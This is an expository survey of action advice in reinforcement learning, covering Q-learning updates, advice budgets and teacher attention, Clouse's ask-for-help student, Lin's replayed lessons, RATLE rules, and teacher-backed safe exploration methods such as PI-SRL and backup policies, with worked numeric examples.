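# Action advice from teachers to reinforcement learners: from asking for help to advice budgets, and what it offers safe delegation

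## Learning with a teacher: the setting, the measures and the terms

Action advising is a way of training a reinforcement learner, a program that learns a task by trial and error, with help from a *teacher* that already knows the task. The teacher, which may be another program or a person, suggests what the learner, called the *student*, should do in its present situation, usually only a limited number of times during training. The student takes the suggestion and continues learning from what happens next. Research on such arrangements began in the early 1990s, and most of it has tried to make learning faster. Trial and error needs a great deal of experience, and *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the motive for much of the work it surveys. It adds that gathering experience can be dangerous, since a robot may damage itself while it explores.

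### States, actions and values

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), divides a task into steps. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings and chooses an *action*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. One of the book's examples is an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go back to its charger. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat, because somebody then has to rescue the robot and recharge it.

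A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward in the long run. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Many tasks consist of *episodes*, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. When an episode ends, a *reset* returns the agent to a starting state. The next episode does not depend on how the last one went, so a failure affects at most one episode. Other tasks, such as running a chemical plant, have no natural end, and the agent may not get a reset after a failure.

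Most students in this literature learn *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated total future reward of taking that action there and acting well afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest one. Early in training the values are wrong, so the agent must sometimes try actions that look worse. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that agents exploring at random waste much of their time in irrelevant parts of the task, and that most exploration methods don't account for the risk of the actions they try.

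### How advice enters the update

Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, corrects one Q-value after every step. Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

where max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest Q-value among the actions b available in the new state. The reward plus this discounted value makes a fresh estimate of what the action was worth. The old estimate moves towards the fresh one by a fraction α, the learning rate.

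The formula has no term for who chose the action. Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy whatever policy produced the experience, so it can learn from an action chosen by a teacher just as it can from one chosen at random. In Torrey and Taylor's *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), students therefore treat advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration". The student performs the advised action instead of its own choice, observes the reward and the next state, and updates as it would after any other step. This approach usually comes with two assumptions. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) states that its student always follows the advice, and Da Silva's survey found that most work assumes the advice is reliable.

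Suppose a student has two actions in some state, left with a Q-value of 2 and right with a Q-value of 0. Without advice it usually goes left. If it picks at random with probability ε = 0.05, half of those picks are also left, so it takes forty visits on average to try right once. If the teacher advises right and the student follows, it receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 10. With a discount of 0.9, the new estimate for right is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Q-value moves halfway from 0 to that estimate, reaching 5. That is more than 2, so on its next visit the student goes right without advice.

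The student may also learn nothing at first from the same advice. Suppose that right is the first of ten moves on the way to a reward of 10, that the moves before the last earn nothing, and that the student still values all the states along the way at 0. The fresh estimate is then 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. Right stays at 0 and left stays at 2, so the student goes left again on its next visit, although the advice was correct and the student followed it. Each complete trip carries value back from the reward by only one more move. The first trip raises only the tenth move's value, to 5. The second raises the tenth to 7.5 and the ninth to 2.25, and the first move's value does not rise above 0 until the tenth trip.

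Learners can shorten this wait by updating several recent actions at once. In Sutton and Barto's example of a path through a grid to a rewarded square, a one-step method strengthens only the last action before the goal, while a ten-step method strengthens the last ten. The students in Torrey and Taylor's experiments used algorithms with a similar effect, which keep a fading record of recent actions and share each correction among them.

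Even when the student learns nothing from a single update, advice still changes which state it reaches next. If each of those ten states offers two actions, a student acting at random gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average, whereas a student advised ten times in a row reaches the reward on the first attempt. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about students that store their values in a neural network, which are more likely to reach critical states deep in the task if they follow a teacher consistently.

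Correct advice can also be bad for a particular student. A teacher normally recommends the action with the highest Q-value in its own table, and Fachantidis and colleagues observe that those values hold only if the student keeps following the teacher's policy afterwards. A student that gets only occasional advice will mostly follow its own policy. Another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a grid with a cliff along one side, shows this problem. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning finds the best path, which runs right along the edge, but a learner that still makes one move in ten at random keeps falling off. A related algorithm that takes its own random moves into account learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. A teacher with perfect Q-values would advise the path along the edge, but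 a student that was still exploring would do better to ignore that advice.

### Advice and other kinds of help

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) found that researchers had used the word "advice" for constraints, preferences, feedback and even demonstrations. They propose limiting it to signals that a teacher can give without carrying out the task. *Action advice* is a narrower term for a suggestion of which action to take in the student's current state.

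For a robot at a junction in a maze, action advice might be "turn right here". In a demonstration, the teacher steers a robot from the entrance to the exit, and the student learns from the recording. Da Silva's survey treats demonstration as a dense form of action advice, but demonstration requires more of the teacher, who must be able to perform the whole task, sometimes with a body quite unlike the student's. For action advice, Torrey and Taylor require only that the teacher and student share a set of actions. The two can use different learning algorithms and represent the state differently.

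A teacher gives an approval signal after the robot has acted. For example, the robot turns left and a person watching presses a button for "bad". This takes the least work from the teacher, who has to recognise poor behaviour but does not need to know what would have been better. Corrective feedback also comes after the action, but it tells the robot what it should have done. Neither can prevent the robot from making a mistake the first time. This matters little in a maze, but a robot at the top of a staircase could fall.

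With shaped rewards, the designer changes the reward itself, for instance by adding a small bonus for every step that brings the robot nearer to the exit. In the update, shaping alters r, while action advice alters only which a the student tries. Sutton and Barto warn against using rewards to tell an agent how to do its task. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Some forms of shaping provably leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but the designer has to build them with care. Action advice doesn't change the goal, so the student can still learn from the true reward that a suggestion was poor.

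### Who starts the exchange, and what it costs

Advice is *teacher-initiated* when the teacher watches the student and decides when to advise. It is *student-initiated* when the student sends a request, called a *query*, and the teacher answers. It is *jointly initiated* when the student asks and the teacher decides whether the situation deserves an answer. According to *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021), research on limited advice began with the teacher-initiated form and took up the other two later. Names for these forms vary between authors. The scheme that Da Silva and colleagues call "learner-driven" also covers joint initiation, because it lets the teacher decline to answer.

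The *advice budget* is a fixed limit on how many times the teacher may give advice during training. In the formal version by Fachantidis and colleagues, the teacher chooses at each step whether to advise an action or stay silent, and must stay silent once the budget is used up. Torrey and Taylor imposed the limit with human students in mind, because people have limited patience and attention. They also note that some settings restrict communication, and that too much advice could hold back a student who differs a lot from the teacher. When the budget is small, a common approach is to save advice for states where the choice of action makes a large difference to later reward, a property known as state importance.

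An advice budget limits how much advice the teacher gives, but not how much it has to watch. A teacher that decides when to give advice must look at every state the student visits, even if it advises in only a few of them. The number of states the teacher has to look at is the *teacher attention* that a method requires. This may be a small burden for a program, but people get tired, and Da Silva and colleagues consider constant observation impractical in many situations. If the student asks for advice instead, the teacher doesn't have to watch, but the method then relies on the student to notice when it needs help.

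### Measuring what a teacher adds

Researchers judge a teacher mainly by the student's learning curve, which plots reward per episode against the amount of training. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe the usual ways of reading this curve and a weakness in each. The "jumpstart" is the improvement in performance at the very beginning, so it does not measure learning. Final performance is the level at which the curve flattens out, but it can be hard to tell whether a learner has stopped improving, and two learners may reach the same level after very different amounts of experience. The time a student takes to reach a chosen level depends on which level is chosen.

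The most common measure in work on advice is the *area under the learning curve*, the total reward earned during training. Starting well and improving quickly both increase it, but it also depends on how long the experiment runs. Suppose one student earns 90 points an episode from the start, while another earns nothing for 100 episodes and then 100 points an episode. The first has the larger area if the experiment runs for fewer than 1,000 episodes, and the second if it runs for more.

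Torrey and Taylor measured the area under the learning curve and did not expect teaching to change final performance. Q-learning theory partly supports this expectation. If a student stores its values in a table, uses suitable learning rates and keeps updating every action in every state, its estimates converge to the correct values, and a finite amount of advice, good or bad, does not change that. Students that approximate their values have no such guarantee. To keep the teacher's skill out of the measurement, Torrey and Taylor paused training every few episodes and tested the student with no advice, exploration or learning. A curve drawn from these tests also leaves out what the student broke or lost while training between them.

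### Resets, traps and regret

The convergence result requires that the student can return to every state and try again. The can-collecting robot meets this condition because someone rescues it when its battery runs flat. Without rescue, it would earn no more reward after its first flat battery. A *trap* is a state from which good long-run reward is permanently out of reach, or an action that leads to such a state.

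Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell in advance which is which, and it cannot try both. Without a further assumption or outside help, no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result.

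Resets are one such assumption, and Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured their effect in *REVERSAL-BENCH*. A state is irrecoverable if no sequence of actions leads back to the starting conditions. (This is close to the definition of a trap but wider, since Heaven has no way back either.) In one simulated task, a robot arm moved objects around a table, and any object that fell off stayed out of reach. As the targets came closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended irrecoverably rose from 10% to 95% for learners without resets, but stayed at zero for learners with a reset after each episode. When a shelf just below the edge caught the objects, the share was zero for learners without resets too. Objects left the table just as often, so the damage came from irreversibility rather than the difficulty of the task.

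If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of falling into a trap at each step, it has a 37% chance of still being free after 1,000 steps and almost no chance after 10,000. If resets split the same run into episodes of 100 steps, the agent falls into a trap in about one episode in ten, but the next reset frees it.

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. The reference is usually the best possible policy, but Plaut and colleagues use the teacher's policy, which need not be the best, and start teacher and student from the same state. The starting point of the comparison matters as much as the choice of reference. Suppose the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell. An agent that enters Hell at once has a regret of about 1,000 after 1,000 steps against a reference policy that went to Heaven. Some definitions instead compare the two policies only on the states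 the agent itself reached. Every action in Hell is equally good, so under those definitions the agent adds no regret once it is there.

A student can consult a teacher to learn faster or to avoid a trap. When the aim is to learn faster, missing a piece of advice slows training, but the student can make up the time later. To avoid a trap, the student lets the teacher choose the action, an arrangement called *delegation*, and can lose all the reward that would have followed if it misses one query. The work on early advice-takers, advice budgets and learning curves is almost entirely about learning faster, and formal guarantees about traps came much later.

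## 1991 to 1997: teachers who interrupt, advice written as rules, and a learner that asks for help

By around 1990, researchers had mostly tried reinforcement learners on simple problems such as balancing a pole or finding a route, and several studies had found that they took a long time to converge even on these. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, attributed much of this slowness to luck, because a learner has to reach its goal by chance once before it has any success to learn from. A learner moving at random needs about a thousand attempts to complete the ten-move path described earlier, and about a million to complete a path of twenty moves.

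Outside help was an obvious remedy. According to García and Fernández, John McCarthy was the first to propose a program that learns from external advice, in 1959. In 1991 Paul Utgoff and Jeffery Clouse described two sources of training information, the rewards that follow from acting and a teacher's advice about which action to take next. The methods of the next few years were attempts to combine the two.

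### A person who watches and steps in

In Clouse and Utgoff's *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992), as García and Fernández describe it, a person watches the student through a small interface and supplies an action whenever they think it necessary. The student treats that action as the correct choice for its current state, and otherwise follows the policy it is learning. This would now be called teacher-initiated action advice without a budget.

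The method also had to account for the fading record of recent actions that many students keep, which doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Suppose a student in a maze goes left twice, into a dead end, and the teacher then leads it to the exit. If the record is intact, the two wrong turns get some of the credit for the reward at the exit. Clouse and Utgoff's system tracked the student's overall progress, and when performance stopped improving, it cleared the record before the teacher supplied any actions. Credit then went only to the teacher's moves and to whatever the student did after them.

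The system had no rule for when a person should step in. García and Fernández criticize all methods in which the teacher takes the initiative for relying on people's own sense of when help is needed and for requiring someone to watch all the time. Even for a small task of a thousand fifty-step episodes, at one second a step, the person has to watch for nearly fourteen hours, though they may speak only a few dozen times. In return, an attentive person can stop a mistake before the student makes it.

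### Lessons that the student replays

Lin assumed that experts would be available only part of the time, so a student needed their help with the hardest part of the search and then had to continue alone. The teacher performs the task once from some starting state, and the system records every state, action and reward as a "taught lesson". The student then replays the recording repeatedly, updating its values each time as if it had taken the actions itself. This is a demonstration rather than action advice. Students also replayed their own past attempts in this way, a technique called experience replay that deep reinforcement learners later used.

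Replay helps most where ordinary advice is slowest to take effect. In the ten-move example, a student without replay would have to follow its teacher down the whole path twenty times before it preferred the right first move on its own. With a recording, the teacher goes down the path once and the student makes the twenty passes in memory. Lin also replayed each lesson backwards, from the last move to the first, so that each update used a value the student had just corrected. In the example, this reduces the number of passes needed from twenty to eleven.

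Too much replay could hurt learning, because the students stored their values in neural networks, and a network trained too often on the same few experiences becomes too specific to them. After each play, Lin's program therefore picked each taught lesson for replay with a probability that fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over training, which reduced the teacher's influence as the student gained its own experience.

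A student could instead have copied the teacher, by learning which action the teacher takes in each situation. Lin objected that a copier needs examples of most of the situations it will ever meet, needs the teacher back whenever it meets a new one, and can't do better than the teacher. The last limit matters for people who teach robots, because a person sees things that the robot's sensors miss, and the best action given what the person sees may be a poor one for the robot. A student that replays lessons works out for itself what each action was worth. If an action in the lesson led to a situation that the student now considers bad, the student becomes less likely to repeat that action. Even bad examples therefore teach it something, although Lin expected students to gain more from experts than from novices.

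The test was a survival game on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. The student could see only the area around it and had to collect fifteen pieces of food while four enemies chased it at up to 80% of its speed. It began with 40 units of energy, spent one on each move and gained 15 from each piece of food. Its reward was 0.4 for food and −1 for dying, whether an enemy caught it or it ran out of energy. Lin made two lessons by playing the game in the student's place and collecting all the food. Each student then trained on 300 random layouts, and after every 20 layouts it played 50 test layouts with learning switched off.

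The two lessons helped only modestly. In one version of the game, the program exploited the symmetry of the four directions, so whatever the student learned about going north also applied to going south, east and west. In that version, teaching added almost nothing to what the student had already gained from replaying its own attempts. In a harder version without this shortcut, the taught students learned noticeably faster but ended at about the same level as the others. Torrey and Taylor expected the same pattern from their own teachers two decades later.

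A robot that had to dock with its battery charger gained far more from teaching. Docking meant lining up in front of the charger and driving into it hard enough to make a tight connection. Without a teacher, the robot soon learned to avoid obstacles, and since the charger was also an obstacle, it never docked. More practice of the same kind would not have solved this problem. After one lesson the robot was able to learn the task, and after four it learned quickly.

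Lin concluded that teaching would matter more as tasks got harder and rewards rarer. The evidence came from two versions of one game and a robot, so this was more a reasonable expectation than an established result.

### Rules typed into the network

A teacher can write a rule once and have it apply in every situation that fits its condition, whereas a recorded lesson covers only one path and an intervention only one moment. In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik (1994) let an observer watch the student and occasionally write suggestions in a simple programming language. Their system, RATLE, built each suggestion into the neural network that estimated the student's Q-values. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) gives a fuller account.

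Their student played a simple video game with enemies, obstacles and objects worth collecting. It could move or push in any of four directions, or do nothing. It divided its surroundings into sectors and measured what percentage of each one enemies, obstacles and other kinds of object took up. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of university course slides on the 1994 paper, reproduces one of the rules:

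*If an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north, move east and then north.*

The two moves take the student round the obstacle, which then shelters it on its western side.

RATLE first translated the words into things the student could sense. "Near" and "west" became combinations of readings from particular sectors. It then had to put the rule into the network, which passed the sensor readings to a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit added up its inputs, weighting some more than others, and switched on when the total was high enough. The hidden units then raised or lowered the outputs, which were the Q-values, one for each action. RATLE added new hidden units for the rule and left the existing ones alone.

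One new unit had to switch on only when both halves of the condition were true. If each half has a weight of 4 and the unit switches on at 6, an enemy to the west contributes only 4, but an enemy and an obstacle together contribute 8. Towell and Shavlik (1994) introduced this method of turning rules into units in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. They combined written knowledge of a subject with classified examples to sort cases into categories, mainly in molecular biology. Maclin and Shavlik extended the method to a network that was already learning to act.

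The new unit is connected to the output for moving east. If the student values east at 0.2 and its best alternative at 0.5, and the connection adds 0.5, east rises to 0.7 whenever the rule applies, so the student goes east. The rule also includes a second move, so the network has to track that it is partway through a plan. RATLE did this by feeding the previous step's units and actions back in as inputs. A second new unit switches on if the condition held one step ago and the student moved east, and it raises the value of going north. If the student went somewhere else, perhaps to explore, this unit stays off and the plan ends. The same method allowed loops, such as a rule that made a student surrounded by enemies keep pushing and moving east until it could no longer push or was no longer surrounded.

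A RATLE rule changes the student's Q-values directly, as soon as the observer has typed it and before the student has any experience of what it recommends. Action advice changes only what the student tries, and in the ten-move example the student made the same mistake on its next visit.

The same directness means that a bad rule distorts the student's values as soon as it arrives. RATLE relied on later learning to correct this, since each update adjusts the connections that carry a rule along with all the others. Suppose going east in the example is really worth only 0.1. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the truth, east falls from 0.7 to 0.64, then to 0.59, 0.54 and, after the fourth bad experience, 0.49. East is then worth less than the alternative, so the student stops following the rule. Nandivada describes poor advice as being "washed out" in this way. The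 student has to suffer a bad rule's consequences, four times in this example, before it stops following the rule, which is tolerable in a video game that starts again.

Nandivada also gives the results of the main experiment, in which the students trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for another 2,000. A comparison student trained for 3,000 episodes without advice.

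| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Objects collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Each of the four sets of advice raised total reward by between 30% and 52%, and the differences were significant at the 99% level. The students also changed in the ways one would expect from their advice, which is more convincing evidence than the totals. Those with rules for eliminating enemies captured nearly three times as many as students without advice. Those with rules for being surrounded survived about 40% longer, the largest gain in survival, but earned the least reward of the four advised groups.

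In another experiment, the students received their advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000, and they converged to the same level of reward each time. The 1994 paper treats this finding as important. It is useful in practice because an observer often doesn't know what to say until the student has made some mistakes, and waiting to see them did not lower the student's eventual level of reward. The student does miss the reward that earlier advice would have brought in the meantime, so early advice would still score higher by the area under the learning curve.

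Nandivada considered it a weakness that the 1994 system took only one piece of advice. Maclin and Shavlik addressed this in 1996 and found that more advice later in training brought further gains. Their method also did better than a naive way of using the same advice. They claimed these gains for good advice, and all four sets of advice in the table were meant to help.

Maclin and colleagues tried other kinds of rule in 2005. In one version, the teacher specified that the Q-value of an action should be high or low in certain states. In the next, the teacher only had to say that one action was better than another. For example, the teacher could tell players keeping a ball away from opponents that holding it was better than passing when the nearest opponent was at least eight metres away. García and Fernández think this is a more natural way for people to give advice. It is close to action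 advice given ahead of time for a whole set of states.

### A student that asks for help

In each of these methods the teacher chose what to offer and when. Clouse (1996) set out to combine learning from an expert with learning from reward in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The resulting method, which Clouse called "Ask for Help", left the timing to the student. As García and Fernández describe it, the student sends a query, the teacher answers with the action it would take in the student's place, and the student performs that action and learns from the result in the usual way. Clouse gave the student two ways of deciding when to ask.

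*Uniform asking* spreads the queries evenly over training. A single setting fixes the percentage of steps on which the student asks. At 10%, a student that trains for 50,000 steps sends about 5,000 queries. Their timing doesn't depend on what the student knows or where it is, so at this rate the student will reach a dangerous step without asking nine times out of ten.

In *uncertainty asking*, the student asks for advice when its highest and lowest Q-values in the current state differ by less than a chosen threshold, because nearly equal values give it no grounds for choosing between actions. This works well at the very beginning. A student that starts with every value at 0 asks everywhere, and as it learns which actions are better, the gaps between values should widen and the queries should stop.

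In some tasks the gaps between the values of different moves never grow large enough. García and Fernández point to mazes, where the states connect so closely that the true values of different moves are nearly the same. Suppose the reward for reaching the exit is 1, and each move after the first multiplies its value by 0.95. If a student ten moves from the exit steps in the right direction, it gets the reward on its tenth move, so that step is worth 0.95⁹, or 0.63. If it steps the opposite way, it has to come back and arrives two moves later, so that step is worth 0.95¹¹, or 0.57. The gap between these true values is only 0.06, even if the student has explored the whole maze a thousand times and knows precisely which way to go.

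The gap is not much wider elsewhere. It is largest one move from the exit, where the correct step is worth 1 and the opposite step 0.90. With a threshold of 0.1, the student will therefore keep asking in every state, however long it trains. With a threshold of 0.05, it stops asking near the exit but still asks when it is fifteen or more moves away.

Lowering the threshold further stops these pointless queries but makes the student more likely not to ask when it needs help. The first time the student reaches the exit, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of its last move from 0 to 0.5, while the other moves from that square stay at 0. The gap between them is now 0.5, five times what it will be once the student has learned the correct values. So in a maze the rule does nearly the reverse of what was intended, because the student stops asking after a single success, when it has barely tried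 the other moves, and may start asking again after it has tried them all.

A student's values for different actions may be similar because it lacks the experience to tell the actions apart, or because it knows them well and has found that the choice hardly matters. Only the first is a reason to ask for help. Researchers call it *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of experience and shrinks with more data. The gap between two estimates does not show how much data lies behind either of them. Teachers in later work used the same gap, taken from their own well-trained values, to find states in which a wrong choice would lose a lot of reward. A 2016 study compared Clouse's rule with such methods.

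### Speed first, and safety on the side

None of these methods was primarily a safety measure. Maclin and Shavlik wanted to reduce the large number of training episodes that reinforcement learning needs. Lin came closest to a concern with safety, arguing that trial and error can damage a student in a hostile environment and that the faster it learns, the less damage it is likely to suffer. This is true on average, but faster learning only reduces the number of accidents and doesn't prevent them all. Lin's students died often. Even after training, the best of them was caught by an enemy in 32% of its games and ran out of energy in another 28%. The experiment could run only because the program brought the student back after each death with everything it had learned.

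García and Fernández later included most of this work in their survey of safe reinforcement learning, though they note that not all the methods they group under prior knowledge were built for risky tasks. They think advice suits such tasks anyway, for two reasons. A teacher leads the student to the promising parts of a task, so the student needs less experience, and a teacher can also supply a safe action at the moment one is needed. Their table of methods lists "similar Q-values" as the form of risk for Clouse's learner, which makes a small gap between Q-values a kind of danger signal.

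It is a poor one, as the grid with a cliff along one side shows. A new student arrives at the edge with all four of its actions valued at 0. The gap is zero, so it asks, and the teacher correctly tells it to walk along the edge. The student loses a point for the step and, with a learning rate of 0.5, lowers that action's value to −0.5. On its next visit the gap is 0.5, above the threshold of 0.1, so it doesn't ask. The action the teacher recommended now has the lowest value, so the student picks one of the other three, which are still at 0 because it has never tried them. One of those goes over the cliff. In the grid, a student that falls loses 100 points and returns to the start, so it can walk back to the edge and avoid repeating the mistake, but without a reset it would not get another visit.

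## 1998 to 2012: teachers used to keep exploration out of danger

A student can check how much experience it has by comparing its current situation with earlier ones, which is more direct than using the gap between its Q-values. Hailu and Sommer built a robot learner around this comparison in 1998, fifteen years before Torrey and Taylor published their work on advice budgets. During those years, several groups used teachers mainly to stop a machine from damaging itself while it learned.

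### Asking in unfamiliar states

In Hailu and Sommer's method, as García and Fernández describe it in their survey, the student is a neural network that starts with no units. In its first state, it asks the teacher for an action and adds a unit that covers a small region around that state. If a later state is more than a fixed distance from the nearest unit, the student treats it as new, asks again and adds another unit. It asks less often, and eventually stops, as its units cover more of the states it visits.

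This trigger doesn't depend on rewards, so it avoids the false alarms that Clouse's rule produced in mazes. But it fails at the edge of the cliff, as Clouse's rule did, because the student asks once and then treats the edge as familiar, even though it has tried only one of the four actions there.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014; first published in 2012) kept the distance trigger and also limited what the student could try in familiar states. Its method, PI-SRL, is for tasks in which actions are quantities, such as a steering angle, so the student can try slight variations on actions it knows. The student stores cases, each made up of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the reward that follows. A state is "known" if it lies within a distance θ of a stored case. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance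 between consecutive states when the teacher is in control. In their experiments, the teacher was a simple hand-written controller that did the task safely but not well.

In the first stage, the student copies the teacher. Its store of cases starts empty, so the teacher makes every decision at first, and each decision in an unknown state becomes a new case. In a known state, the student repeats the action of the nearest case. García and Fernández found that the simpler method of only recording the teacher didn't work for a simulated helicopter. A student with 600,000 recorded cases from 100 flights crashed continually, because small copying errors added up and carried it into states far from any recording, which are the states where the teacher takes over in PI-SRL.

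In the second stage, the student tries to improve on the teacher:

1. It runs the copied policy for a while and averages the rewards that follow each stored case, to get the case's value.
2. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus a small random change. A setting called σ controls the typical size of the change.
3. In an unknown state, the teacher acts until the student is back in a known one.
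4. After the episode, the student learns from it only if the total reward came within 5% of the best so far. A changed action replaces the stored one if it turned out better than expected, and the states in which the teacher acted join the store. When the store is full, the student drops the cases it uses least.

In one test, a car had to park in a garage without hitting the walls or an obstacle. The student copied its teacher in about 50 attempts without a collision, then tried to improve over 500 attempts. García and Fernández averaged the results over ten runs. With σ at 0.0009, the student had no collisions but got only slightly better. With σ at 0.09, it earned the most reward but collided in an average of 78.8 of the 500 attempts. Larger values of σ led to more collisions and less reward.

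The helicopter had to hover near a fixed point for 6,000 steps, and it crashed if it drifted more than 20 metres away, flew faster than 5 metres a second, or spun or tilted too far. The teacher scored about −78,000 per episode. At a medium σ, the student averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 episodes, less than half the teacher's penalty, and never crashed. At a high σ, it averaged about −15,000 and crashed a small number of times. The winner of a 2009 helicopter-learning competition scored slightly better than that but crashed far more often.

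These results show that a student can improve a great deal on a safe teacher without an accident, at least in a simulator. How much it can improve depends on how close the better behaviour is to danger. A helicopter that hovers well stays near its target, far from every crash limit, so the student moved away from danger as it improved. The parking teacher took the long way round the obstacle. The better routes passed closer to it, so the student had to risk a collision to find them.

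García and Fernández also tested what happens if conditions change after the copying stage. They tripled the random disturbance in the car's steering and set σ to zero, so that the student never deliberately tried anything new. The car had not collided under this policy before, but now it hit the wall repeatedly, even though the teacher still took over in every unknown state.

### When the teacher takes over too late

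A fixed distance threshold classifies a state just inside it as safe and a state just outside it as risky. In their survey, García and Fernández acknowledge that a student that follows the teacher only beyond the threshold may start doing so too late. The parking car, for example, moved half a metre per step and couldn't brake, and its steering equations give a minimum turning radius of about two metres. If the student is driving straight at a wall and first reaches an unknown state a metre and a half from it, even a perfect teacher can't prevent the collision. The threshold measures the car's distance from stored cases, which may be unrelated to its distance from the wall.

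In 2013 García and colleagues replaced the threshold with PR-SRL, in which the probability that the student follows the teacher rises along an S-shaped curve as the distance to the nearest case grows. Suppose the car drifts away from its known route and the probability on three successive steps is 10%, 30% and 60%. The chance that the teacher has acted at least once is then 75%, possibly before the car has reached the old threshold. One action may not be enough to bring the car back. The curve also never reaches 100%, so the student may still act for itself in an entirely new state, which the old rule would have prevented.

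Control can also pass from teacher to student by degrees within a single action. In 2004, Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, combined the two by a weighted average:

action = k × (student's action) + (1 − k) × (teacher's action)

The weight k starts at 0 everywhere, so the teacher has full control. It rises towards 1 in parts of the task that the student visits often, and slowly falls again in parts that the student stops visiting. The student also learns mostly by copying the teacher where k is low, and mostly from reward where k is high.

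In the experiments, the teacher moved a robot arm in a straight line to its target, and the student looked for a movement that took less effort. In simulation, effort fell from 258 units to about 229 after 5,000 attempts. On a real arm with seven joints, it fell by about 20% in 120 attempts. The real arm could reach its target from the first attempt because the teacher already knew how.

For the first 10 to 20 attempts, however, the real arm did worse than the teacher would have done alone. The untrained student's action was to stay still, so averaging it with the teacher's command produced a slow lift. Averaging could also be dangerous near an obstacle. If the teacher steers left and the student steers right, both actions may be safe, but their average goes straight into the obstacle. PR-SRL avoids this because it always performs one action or the other.

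### Predicting damage before it happens

A more direct way to avoid asking too late is to predict where an action leads. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, which is aimed at industrial plants, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) treat a reward below a chosen limit as damage and call the step that produces it *fatal*. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal step from there. It is *critical* if there is still a safe way out but at least one action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. The student has to stay out of supercritical states, even though they may look harmless.

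Their simulated gas turbine has many such states. More fuel gives more power and so more reward, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. On each step the humming is multiplied by twice the fuel setting, which runs from 0 to 1 and can change by only 0.05 at a time. A reward below −1 is fatal. Reaching a state with the fuel at 0.9 and the humming at 4 earns a reward of 2.66, more than double what the best policy earns on average. If the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming still rises to 6.8 and then to 10.9, and the reward falls to 1.13 and then to −2.04. Keeping or raising the fuel is no better, so the damage is already unavoidable two steps before it happens.

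Before trying an action, the student therefore uses a *safety function* to estimate the lowest reward it would get if it took that action and then handed control to a *backup policy*, which acts as the teacher. If the estimate is below the limit, the student doesn't take the action. The backup policy takes over when the student reaches an unknown state and can't choose a safe action itself.

Many plants already have a controller that can serve as the backup. If not, the student can learn one from recorded data by changing what a Q-value means. The altered value is the worst single reward to come instead of the total:

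Q(s, a) = min over possible s′ of min( r, max_b Q(s′, b) )

The inner part takes the smaller of the immediate reward and the best value the agent can secure from the next state, and the outer part assumes the worst possible next state. A policy that picks the action with the highest such value gives up total reward to make the lowest single reward it might receive as high as possible.

Hans and colleagues ran one experiment with a ready-made backup policy and one with a backup learned from 324 recorded steps of a teacher. Neither run included a fatal step, and both covered much of the area that could be explored safely. The policies they then computed from the data earned rewards between 1.132 and the best possible 1.166 per step. The learned backup was less safe than it could have been, which made the student reject some actions unnecessarily and explore less but did not lead to any fatal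 steps.

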